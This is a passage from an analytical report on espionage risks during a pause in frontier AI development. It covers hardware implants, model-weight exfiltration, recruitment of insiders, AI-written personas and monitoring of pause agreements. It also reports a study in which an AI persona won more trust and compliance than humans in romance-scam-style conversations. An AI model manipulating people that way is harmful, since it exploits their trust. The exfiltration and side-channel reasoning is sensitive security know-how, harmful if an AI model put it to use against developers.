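|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters | Unknown | Almost eight years until discovery | Typed text, in unknown amounts |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months | About seven months until discovery | Access to fewer than 100 organisations |
| XZ Utils | Nearly 28 months | About five weeks until discovery | Apparently nothing |
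| Pagers | 20 to 33 months | Mossad used them before Hezbollah found out | Explosions, no information |
| Walkie-talkies | Unknown | About ten years unused | Explosions, no information |

The three known preparation times fall on both sides of the 24 months used in the earlier worked examples. If all three operations had begun on the first day of a pause, none would have been ready within 12 months, and only SolarWinds would certainly have been ready within 24. In a five-year pause, all three would have been ready with more than two years to spare. In OpenAI's eleven-day pause, even code already on the company's machines would have been useless if it had to lie dormant for two weeks first.

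Three cases are too few to establish a typical time, and they leave out undiscovered operations. The dates for SolarWinds and XZ Utils start from the first known step, which probably came some time after the decision to begin. But an intelligence service that already has a tested implant and a compromised supplier may need far less time for its next target.

### Foreign parts in AI data centres

Many parts of an American AI data centre come from abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, describes this dependence. Chinese factories supply transformers, generators, backup power supplies and copper cables, or components for them. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working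 when it is switched off. TSMC, also Taiwanese, makes most AI chips. When the report appeared, almost all of TSMC's capacity for packaging these chips (joining them to memory and other components) was in Taiwan.

Some of these parts are more useful to a thief than others. Someone who controlled a power transformer could cut off the electricity but could not read a model's weights. A controller inside a server is much closer to the weights, and Harris and Harris call these controllers a "soft underbelly" of AI security.

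The report also makes much more serious allegations, including that TSMC is "likely heavily infiltrated" by Chinese spies and saboteurs. It says back-door electronics are known to have been in Chinese-made electrical transformers, citing a news story about the power grid. It also relays claims from company insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case.

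Most of these sources are anonymous, and redactions hide many technical details. Harris and Harris say only that one should expect ASPEED to be a Chinese target already, which is a reasonable guess but not a finding. Their supply-chain chapters do not identify any AI data centre where someone has found an implant. The dependence on foreign parts is well established, and the earlier cases prove that states tamper with products, but the report does not prove that China has done so inside an AI data centre.

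A former intelligence official said that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to installation. No developer could do that during a pause of a few years. Moving chip packaging to the United States is a smaller change, but it is also slow. One new plant in Arizona was due to open in 2028, with about a tenth of the capacity that TSMC planned to have by then.

### The disputed Supermicro story

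The best-known allegation about altered servers is still disputed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards from the American server company Supermicro. Almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon, had allegedly received the boards.

Apple called Bloomberg's report inaccurate, and Amazon said it had found "no evidence" of malicious chips or altered hardware, according to Fox News' *Officials sound alarm over China's long-term strategy*. Supermicro said it had never found such chips and no customer had told it of any, according to Fortune's *Apple demands Bloomberg retract Chinese hardware hacking story* (2018). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply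 chain story*. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

The security expert Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered the story plausible but did not believe it. He argued that if spies had put chips on large numbers of boards, someone would have published a photograph of one by then. He also thought spies had easier and less obvious ways to get in.

Bloomberg published a longer account in February 2021, citing 14 former officials. Five of them said the FBI had started monitoring the communications of some Supermicro workers around 2012. This time Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, treated the attack as real and said it had been going on since at least 2008. Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said it had hired an outside firm to investigate its products and had never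 found a malicious chip. It also quoted the NSA as saying the agency could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred.

Even if the FBI investigated, that would not prove that anyone had found an altered server. The story is too uncertain to use as evidence of how long such an operation takes.

### From an altered machine to a copy of the weights

A working implant may still not be enough to steal the weights. It could be in a machine that never handles the model. A large model also runs on many chips at once, so an altered server may hold only part of it. The company may encrypt the weights whenever they are not in use, and a thief still has to get any copy out of the building.

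Model weights are much harder to steal than typed documents because they contain far more data. A hidden device that could send out one kilobyte a second unnoticed, far more than a typist produces, would need about 63 years to send a two-terabyte model. It could send a decryption key, usually a few dozen bytes long, in a fraction of a second. The key would be useless by itself but very useful to an intelligence service that also had an insider who could take the encrypted files.

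Harris and Harris report a similar argument about side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through radio waves, sound or vibration. These leaks may be too small to carry the weights but large enough to reveal a key. Harris and Harris suspect that some states could steal weights this way under certain conditions, but the report redacts their reasons for thinking so. They also describe a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed a small AI model's architecture from its hardware's power use. A thief needs the architecture to run stolen weights, so even a limited implant could contribute to a theft.

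An operation that needs both an implant and an employee is harder to finish in a short pause. Suppose each has a lead time close to 24 months, as in the earlier examples, and their timing is independent. If work on both starts on the first day, the chance that both are ready is under 1% after 12 months, 25% after 24 months and 93% after 60 months. For a single method, the chances were 8%, 50% and 97%.

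### Purchases during a pause

A company would probably keep buying some equipment during a pause, and new implants could arrive with it. Harris and Harris point out that data centres constantly need new components for maintenance and repairs. Many critical components also have waiting lists of several years, so equipment that the company ordered before the pause could keep arriving long after it began, and a hostile manufacturer would have years to prepare for a known delivery. If the company did stop buying equipment, few new implants could arrive, but any old ones would stay in place.

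Under Plan A, computing power would keep growing, so every hardware delivery would give spies another opportunity to plant an implant. The table shows the chance that at least one new working implant arrives, assuming each delivery has a 0.1% chance of containing one that gets past the company's checks.

| Purchases during the pause | 2 weeks | 12 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
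| Spare parts only, 10 deliveries a year | 0.04% | 1% | 5% |
| Steady, 100 deliveries a year | 0.4% | 10% | 39% |
| 100 deliveries in the first year, then 50% more each year | 0.4% | 10% | 73% |

In this example, a company that buys only spare parts for five years is safer than one that buys normally for one year. Purchasing can therefore matter more than the length of the pause for this method.

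The table treats deliveries as independent, but one compromised supplier could affect many of them. If the company has ten suppliers, each with a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18%, however many orders the company places. Growth therefore adds less risk if the company keeps using the same suppliers than if shortages force it to find new ones. The figures also assume that the service can already alter the goods. A service that started from nothing on the first day of the pause would probably miss the first year's deliveries, so expansion late in a long pause would help it most.

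Replacing equipment removes old implants but may bring in new ones. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and one in 1,000 contains an implant, so ten servers have implants. If the company replaces every server over five years with equipment that is just as likely to be altered, it will again have about ten implants at the end. The number falls only if the new servers come from a cleaner source. If they were a tenth as likely to contain an implant, the data centre would have about one.

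The Moscow embassy faced the same problem when it needed 250 new typewriters and the NSA could get only 50, which it put in the most sensitive areas. Six of the 44 old machines that the NSA shipped home contained bugs, and inspectors found another seven among the typewriters that had stayed in Moscow. The replacement equipment travelled under guard with tamper-evident seals, and Maneki reports that, as far as the NSA knew, the Soviets did not interfere with it. That shipment weighed about ten tons, whereas a developer would have to protect deliveries for entire data centres.

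Software updates also continue during a pause. A company that refuses them leaves known weaknesses open, and attackers can now exploit a newly discovered weakness within hours. Waiting before installing each update is a compromise, and it is easier for a company that is not racing its competitors, especially if the weights are on an isolated network. A three-month wait would have kept out the XZ Utils backdoor, which Freund exposed after five weeks, but not the tainted SolarWinds updates, which first went out in March 2020 and went unnoticed until November.

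## How long it takes to cultivate a source

An intelligence service that recruits an existing employee has to change one person's mind, but it does not have to get anyone hired or promoted, or wait for a company to buy an altered machine. The standard method is slow, but some recruits handed over secrets within a few months of the first contact. Many other spies made the first approach themselves.

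### The recruitment cycle

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the CIA's journal, describes the six-step cycle that the agency's officers work through. Spotting means finding people who could supply the information. Assessing means checking that a person has access to it and working out what might motivate them to help. In the developing step, the officer builds a relationship and sees how the person responds to small requests. In the recruiting step, the person agrees to spy. Handling covers the training, meetings and assignments that follow. Finally, the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends the contact.

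Burkett doesn't say how long any of these steps takes, but developing probably takes longest because it depends on the other person. A service can do much of the spotting and assessing without the target noticing, especially in AI, where researchers sign papers and often list their employers online. Developing requires repeated meetings, as the officer goes from acquaintance to friend to confidant. The requests also grow gradually, from a first request for something like an internal telephone directory, in Burkett's example, to real secrets, which are easier to ask for by then. An officer who hurries may frighten the person away or prompt a report to the employer. CIA training discourages blackmail, even though it may look quicker, because people who spy under threat tend to do as little as they can.

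The pace varies even for one recruiter. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered information for a Chinese official. In the late 1990s Kuo befriended James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from his country club, and began buying papers on Asian affairs from him for $800 to $1,500 each. When Fondren returned to government work in 2001 and regained his Top Secret clearance, Kuo had already been paying him for about four years.

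Kuo's second source took less time to cultivate. He met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retiring and wanted a well-paid consulting job. Kuo claimed to be setting up a firm that would need him. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas and asked first for public reports, then for restricted ones. Bergersen passed him secret information about American arms sales to Taiwan, believing it was going to the Taiwanese. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, at most a little over two years after they met.

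### Volunteers and recruits in Herbig's data

Herbig's study, written for the US defence department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage-related offences. It updates *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008), which covered 173 people up to 2007. Most of the 209 went to prison, though a few defected, died or received immunity first. The table groups them by when they began offending.

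| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for one to five years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Across the whole period, 120 people volunteered, 87 were recruited, and two were unclassified. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Cultivation by a foreign service therefore accounts for just over a quarter of known cases. The categories can overlap, though, because a friend may be working for a service, as Kuo was.

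Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, divided loyalties for 52, and resentment, usually over treatment at work, for 27. Herbig defines divided loyalties as putting another country or cause before the United States. Money has become less dominant. Among those who began since 1990, it was the main motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. Of everyone who began in that period, 68% received no payment. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980.

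Of the 155 people who passed information, three quarters spied for at least a year, and 36% for at least five. A source who started on the first day of a one-year pause would therefore probably still be spying when it ended. Some of these people stopped well before they were caught, so they escaped detection for longer than they spied. The figures also exclude any time spent cultivating them beforehand.

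Volunteers may be over-represented among known spies. They most often volunteered by contacting an embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies likely to receive such offers. A source whom a foreign officer approached quietly is easier to miss. The most recent group also includes leakers, and seven of the group's disclosures were made to the public rather than to a foreign state. If seven different volunteers made those disclosures, excluding those volunteers would lower the volunteers' share from 59% to 54%.

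The data cover Americans and mostly concern government secrets, so they fit AI companies only loosely. AI companies employ many foreigners, some of whom have relatives within reach of a foreign state. Constantin notes that Anthropic warns of state pressure on its staff in its stock-market filing, so coercion might matter more there than among the Americans Herbig studied.

### Volunteers during a short pause

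Volunteers can spy even during a brief pause, since the foreign service spends no time preparing them. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000. According to Burkett, he meant to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy, won his confidence by stressing his safety, and Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. He kept spying until his arrest in 1994. Theodore Hall, who worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, also volunteered.

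A volunteer could therefore come forward during a pause of two weeks, but a longer pause makes it more likely that someone will. Suppose 50 employees have full access to a model's weights, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of offering them to a foreign state. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% in two weeks, 22% in one year and 71% in five years.

People who offer to spy also don't always deliver. More than a quarter of the people in Herbig's most recent group never managed to pass anything. Someone who offers to steal model weights still has to get them out of the company, and the buyer may suspect a trap.

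### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees is a closer parallel to spying on an AI developer, because Twitter was a San Francisco technology company. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to US prosecutors, he met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, in June 2014, when a Saudi group toured Twitter's office. They met again in London that December, and the aide gave him a luxury watch. About a week later, and about six months after first contact, Abouammo began looking up private details of an account that criticised the Saudi royal family.

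The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. He met the same aide in Washington in May 2015 and started opening users' private data about a week later. Over the next six months he looked at more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter confronted him in December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of crimes that included acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged Alzabarah but could not arrest him.

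Twitter's internal tools already let both men see the data, so neither needed a promotion or a new job to get it. The records were also small enough to read on a screen, which makes them more like an AI company's training methods than its model weights.

### A recruiter on LinkedIn

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who was behind on his mortgage, received a LinkedIn message in February 2017 from someone who presented himself as a recruiter. This person led him to a man in Shanghai who claimed to work for a think tank. Mallory visited the man in March and April and soon concluded that he was dealing with Chinese intelligence. He came home with a phone adapted for secret messages, and by May he had used it to send classified documents. The FBI arrested him in June. A jury convicted him of espionage-related charges in 2018, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

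Mallory's recruitment took about three months from the first message to the first known delivery. He had left the government but kept classified material, so the recruiter only needed to find someone with secrets and money trouble. LinkedIn made the search easier, but Mallory still travelled twice to meet his contact in person before he sent anything.

### The cases compared

| Source | First contact | First known yield | Interval |
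|---|---|---|---|
| Fondren | 1997 or shortly before | Papers from 1997, with renewed access to secrets from 2001 | Up to about four years |
| Bergersen | 2006 | By February 2008 | At most a little over two years |
| Abouammo | June 2014 | December 2014 | About six months |
| Alzabarah | May 2015, or earlier through others | May 2015 | About a week from the first known meeting with the aide |
| Mallory | February 2017 | May 2017 | About three months |

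Three of the five intervals are six months or less, much shorter than the typical lead time of 24 months in the earlier worked examples. The table includes only men who eventually produced something, so it leaves out people who reported an approach or stopped replying. It also leaves out the time each service spent choosing its targets. Even so, 24 months looks too long for someone who already has access and a reason to cooperate.

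In the worked example, with a typical lead time of 24 months, a six-month pause was long enough for 0.3% of successful cultivations and a 12-month pause for 8%. If half of successful cultivations took nine months or less, with the same spread, those figures would rise to 21% and 72%. A service starting from nothing would still have practically no chance of cultivating a source in a two-week pause.

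Some cultivation does appear to be slow. The Justice Department (2025) charged two Chinese nationals, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with working secretly for China's Ministry of State Security. According to the complaint, intelligence officers and Lai had Chen contact a US Navy employee over social media starting in 2022. In 2025, the complaint says, Chen arranged a tour of an aircraft carrier with the employee and sent the ministry information about the employee. That is about three years of contact, but the department's account does not accuse the employee of handing over any secrets, so the case would not appear in a table of successes. The head of the department's national security division said that services like China's "dedicate years" to recruiting and cultivating people.

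### Fake emails and stalking in 2026

The China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official began with friendly messages, as a recruiter might. Proofpoint, a security firm, attributes the campaigns to a group it calls TA419 (*Hallucinating Credibility*, 2026). In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank to comment on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A second round began on 8 July, according to Markovic's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). Those emails invited experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report.

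In one phishing operation, only people who replied to the opening message received a link, which led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) explains that the opening messages seemed meant to establish trust. That trust had to last only until the target typed a password, so this was credential theft, not source cultivation. The group targeted fewer than ten people, and Stan reports that Proofpoint saw an interest in US policymaking, not in stealing technology. Proofpoint did not say whether anyone lost an account.

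The charges over the stalking of Palantir employees mostly describe surveillance and intimidation. US prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a Russian national, of working for Moscow against the data company because its software helps Ukraine. *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026), an FBI affidavit, dates the alleged conspiracy from 31 July to 8 October 2026. D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the office and carried equipment that his handlers could use to collect data from nearby devices. On 3 September he allegedly followed a woman from the office by car for nearly 30 miles, until she found a police patrol.

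Martin (2026) reports in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* that the handlers sent D'iu profiles of particular employees, covering their relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses". This looks like preparation for recruitment. A recruiter would collect the same information when assessing a target, but so would someone planning to frighten the person. A US official quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026) described the operation as one "to target and harass" employees. Martin reports no attempt to recruit any of them, and it is not clear from the court filings whether the operation obtained any data.

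D'iu's own alleged recruitment through Telegram may have been much quicker than cultivating an engineer. The FBI says Russian services increasingly rely on "disposable agents" of this kind. These agents can watch a building or follow a car, but they have no access to a company's secrets.

None of these incidents shows a foreign service cultivating someone inside an AI developer, but the companies expect it to happen. OpenAI's security briefings draw on past Russian attempts to lure American diplomats into sexual relationships, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

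### Whether AI-written personas shorten cultivation

An AI model can write to a target at any hour in fluent English and remember every earlier conversation. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a think-tank proposal for American intelligence, argues that AI could manage hundreds of developing relationships at once, more than any human officer could. Human officers would still make the finer judgements and run the riskiest operations. The proposal does not measure how much faster recruitment would be.

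*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared an AI model with human operators in week-long conversations modelled on romance scams. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests at a higher rate (46%, against 18% for the humans). This suggests that an AI can build trust at least as quickly as a person can, but complying with a stranger's request in an experiment is much less serious than betraying an employer and risking prison. Abouammo, Alzabarah and Mallory also all met their contacts in person before they are known to have handed anything over, and an AI persona cannot meet anyone in person.

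AI could make a short pause more dangerous by letting an intelligence service make more attempts, even if it did not speed up any single relationship. Suppose each conversation has a 5% chance of ever producing a source, and those that succeed usually take close to 24 months. One conversation then has a 0.4% chance of producing a source within a 12-month pause. If the service runs 100 conversations at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%.

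Approaching 100 people at one company also creates 100 chances for someone to report it. If each person has a 1% chance of telling the security team, the chance of at least one report is 63%, and a single report could lead investigators to the other conversations. The service would be safer if it spread its conversations across several companies, universities and suppliers, but then fewer of its targets would have access to the model it wanted.

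### Motives during a long pause

Nobody has measured how a multi-year pause would affect employees' loyalty, so most claims about it are conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from people who turned to espionage when their careers stalled or their access was about to end.

Herbig describes two engineers who tried to sell information from their work after they retired. Jeffrey Charlton, who worked at Lockheed, took early retirement in 1989, resented the terms and left with classified documents about Navy programmes. He later tried to sell them to an undercover FBI agent for $100,000. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011 and retired with technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He sold some of it for $5,000, also to an undercover FBI agent.

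A paused developer might put more people in this position. It could lay off researchers who train new models, or cut the number of people who can reach the weights, which is a common security measure. Most people who lost access would presumably accept the change. But Charlton and Orr saved their material before they lost access, so the weeks between announcing a cut and making it could be risky.

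Lost pay is another possible motive. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, and a pause could lower the value of those shares or delay a promised bonus. That might make a bribe more tempting, especially to someone who had borrowed against the shares. Well-paid engineers may be harder to bribe, though, than the junior soldiers who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s, and renewed vetting might reveal money trouble before it led to anything worse. The effect on pay would also depend on the form of the pause. Under Plan A, for example, companies would keep selling access to their existing models.

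Some employees who oppose the pause could volunteer to spy without wanting money. They might believe that the pause is delaying cures for disease, or that one country should not hold such a powerful model alone. Herbig's category of divided loyalties, which includes commitment to a cause, has become almost as common a motive as money. But these employees can also resign, speak to journalists or join another company, all of which are far less risky than spying for a foreign state.

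Suspicion of cheating could make an employee harder or easier to recruit. An American researcher who thought China was secretly training stronger models would have less reason to help China, but might pass the weights to an American group that wanted to resume work. A foreign service could pretend to represent such a group, as Kuo pretended that Bergersen's information was going to Taiwan. An employee who thought their own company was breaking the agreement might give evidence to the other side, perhaps intending only to expose the violation. The foreign service could then press for more, as Cherkashin did with Ames.

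These grievances would probably take time to develop. Few people would betray their company over a two-week interruption, but more might after five years of stalled careers. In the example of 50 employees, suppose each person's annual chance of volunteering doubles from 0.5% to 1% after the first year. The chance of at least one volunteer over five years then rises from 71% to 90%. A pause that employees broadly supported might have the opposite effect, since they would have less reason to help a foreign state and more reason to report a colleague who did.

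## Whether the stolen model is still worth having

A spy may spend two years obtaining a model's weights, only to deliver something the spy's own country can already match. How fast a stolen model loses value depends mostly on who has paused. Rivals will catch up with the best model of a developer that pauses alone, but if the leading rivals pause together, the best model at the start of the pause may still be the best several years later.

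### When one developer pauses alone

Gan's model of two competing countries gives a rough idea of how long the prize lasts. The follower improves through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader halts, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is

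(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and has to rely on its own slower research. If diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes twice as long as the lead, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

However, the 12-month catch-up time is as much an assumption as a result, because Gan took both it and the six-month lag from the group behind Plan A, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. Twelve months would also fit a four-month lag with 94% diffusion, or an eight-month lag with 58%. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of what any country can do.

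The six-month lag is the middle of the group's proposed range of four to eight months. The real gap is uncertain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, while Anthropic calls Chinese developers "not far behind" in model intelligence. A paused developer may also be holding back a model stronger than any public one, which would make its true lead larger.

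The table compares lags of four to eight months with the earlier example, in which half of slow operations take 24 months or less. It assumes that catching up always takes twice as long as the lead and that every operation succeeds if given enough time.

| Follower's lag | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of theft before then, no head start | Chance with a 24-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
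| 4 months | 8 months | 1.4% | 72% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 8% | 79% |
| 8 months | 16 months | 21% | 85% |

An espionage operation that starts when the pause does will usually deliver the weights too late to help a close rival. Even weights that arrive in time may save little. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up saves only three if it gets the weights in month nine. For a follower six months behind, the average saving across all possible lead times is less than a week if the operation has no head start, and about eight months if it has a 24-month head start.

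Stolen training methods lose value too. According to RAND, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a two-year-old method needs about eight times as much computing power as a current one to reach the same performance. A spy who sends home the paused company's methods two years into the pause may find that rivals have better ones.

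A state with no leading AI company of its own would value the stolen weights for longer because it is further behind. But if Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, that state can soon get an equivalent model for free. A unilateral pause therefore mostly benefits spies who are already in place, unless the pause is too short for rivals to catch up or the company's hidden lead is much larger than its public one.

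### When the leading rivals pause together

A coordinated pause holds back the newer models that would make a stolen one obsolete. Weights taken in the third year of a five-year pause could still match the best model anyone is allowed to build. Stolen methods also keep their value if the agreement stops research into better ones.

A party to the agreement could not use a stolen model openly without raising questions, but it could use it secretly for hacking, weapons design or AI research. AI research is probably the greatest threat to the agreement, because it could help a secret project overtake everyone who has stopped.

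The other side needs time to notice such a project and restart its own work. Gan calls this the response window. It shrinks along with the follower's catch-up time, even if both countries obey the rules, because computing power in the model doubles every six months during the pause.

A shorter window requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 in an open race. A country no longer gains by cheating once its chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At the assumed price of monitoring, both countries will pay for that much detection only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the price extends this to month 31.8, while doubling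 it prevents the agreement from starting.

These dates depend heavily on guesses. Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and strategic control. When the paper replaces the example's risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones its scenario implies, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Theft isn't a separate event in the model, but the formula gives an idea of its effect. If stolen methods doubled the speed of the follower's own research, its catch-up time at the start of the pause would fall from 12 months to about eight. If the catch-up time stayed a third shorter throughout the pause, it would drop below 6.9 months within the first six months, instead of in month 18.9.

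The victim might not know about the theft, and would then keep paying for too little monitoring. An inspection system designed to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in a 12-month window would have only about a 23% chance if the window were actually eight months. Cheating would then have an expected payoff of 2.7, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement.

Stolen weights could have a larger effect because they would let the follower catch up with the leader at once. When two countries are equal, any secret progress puts whichever country cheats ahead. Gan finds that no amount of monitoring can deter cheating if any lead is decisive. But if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between countries with equal models and equal computing power can last until month 12.4. A thief with fewer chips would progress more slowly, and having a copy of a model doesn't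 mean knowing how to build a better one.

### Public research and protected weights in Plan A

Plan A would make almost all AI research public, including the code and methods of every leading project. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to spend years cultivating a source for methods that anyone could look up.

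The plan would keep the weights, much of the training data and a few other details secret, in a database that no human could view directly. It calls for protection that holds up against nation-states. According to the plan, a leak would greatly speed up secret projects and make misuse easier, but would not necessarily be fatal. It predicts that strong protection will become necessary once AI models match top human experts, which is also the level at which the main pause begins.

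A state would still gain from stealing a research model, even though everyone could use the finished models as customers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that, under the plan, publicly released models should be bad at AI research. A stolen research model would give the state that missing ability, and nobody would be watching how the state used it.

One safeguard limits the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. *Introducing Plan A* says this is slow enough that copying the weights out over the network would take decades. That would be true only of very large models. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days, and a model would have to exceed 600 terabytes to take 20 years. The plan would also auction the outgoing capacity and publish everything sent through it, so a thief would have to buy capacity and disguise the weights as ordinary research data. If that worked,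 an accomplice could collect them from the public copy without going near the site.

### Secret projects in Plan A

*Introducing Plan A* expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and says a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

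In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. That is about a quarter of one percent of the world total of about 200 million in early 2029. The AI Futures Project says this shortage is the main reason the secret project moves so slowly, even though it can read everyone else's research. One reader took the branch to mean that the project would reach the top-expert level in 2043 and superintelligence in 2044.

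By those dates, a theft in 2036 would give the secret project a top-expert model seven years early, since the main pause freezes AI at that level in 2035. The project might then be only a year from superintelligence, with three years of the pause left. The last step would probably take longer than that because the project would have fewer chips than in 2043, but the time saved is still a strong reason to guard the weights after publishing the research.

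The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% from all causes, not just secret projects, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 in the story, everyone is very confident that no secret project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors. One author puts the chance that such detectors would exist in a world like Plan A's at about two-thirds. They would also be a serious problem for planted employees and cultivated sources.

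A secret project could matter more if everyone else stopped completely. The AI Futures Project, replying to a proposal to dismantle the world's chip factories, said that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring an advantage if the proposal were carried out. A stolen model would also have no legal equivalent to compete with in that case.

### The case for restricting knowledge

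Some critics object to what Plan A would publish. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one commenter feared that researchers would discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case guarding large data centres would achieve very little. The commenter wanted only researchers with security clearances to learn advanced methods, with criminal penalties for passing them on, like those the United States has for radar and nuclear weapons secrets. Because the aim would be to slow AI research everywhere, Chinese officials and researchers would work inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones.

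That arrangement might keep dangerous methods from everyone except the two governments most able to misuse them. Another participant pointed out that both would learn any breakthrough, and either could then use it secretly. The authors also worry that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge companies' safety claims. They consider bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects, but say they are open to stricter limits if there is enough political support.

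The benefit of secrecy depends on how many methods would leak anyway. The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under full transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and 14% if staff and inspectors had to stay on site and could send nothing out. They call these estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. If the estimates are about right, ordinary secrecy would protect only 20 percentage points more of the progress than full transparency, and protecting much more than that would require confining people in conditions close to imprisonment.

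The scenario's example of a breakthrough supports the critics. In 2031 a Chinese company finds early signs of a way for AI models to keep learning on the job, and the news spreads around the world before the American and Chinese presidents agree to ban the technique. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's statement that such a method would be "a huge gift" to secret projects. Those projects would have had it for a while before the ban. Publication is also irreversible, as another commenter noted, whereas a government that starts with secrecy can publish later.

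### Inspectors as a channel for spying

Inspections give each side a lasting, legal presence at the other's most important sites. *Introducing Plan A* explains that under the plan, each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories and install monitoring technology. An intelligence service that placed an officer among the auditors would not need to get anyone hired at an AI company. The officer could learn the layout, meet the staff and see which employees seemed unhappy while doing normal audit work.

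The auditors might not get the weights, because guards would search people for storage devices on the way out. An auditor could still memorise a training method, which would be no loss if the research was already public but would be a loss under a more secretive agreement. According to the plan, people who regularly enter and leave such sites would almost certainly report most of the methods to their governments.

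Security losses of this kind may help explain why arms control is rare. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. In the example, an agreement becomes impossible from the start if monitoring costs about three quarters more than assumed, and a government that expected inspections to expose its secrets might well add that much to its estimate.

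Weapons inspections in Iraq are the best-known precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few intelligence resources of its own and relied on governments for experts, equipment and information. Iraq hid weapons and documents from the inspectors and repeatedly accused them of spying for the United States.

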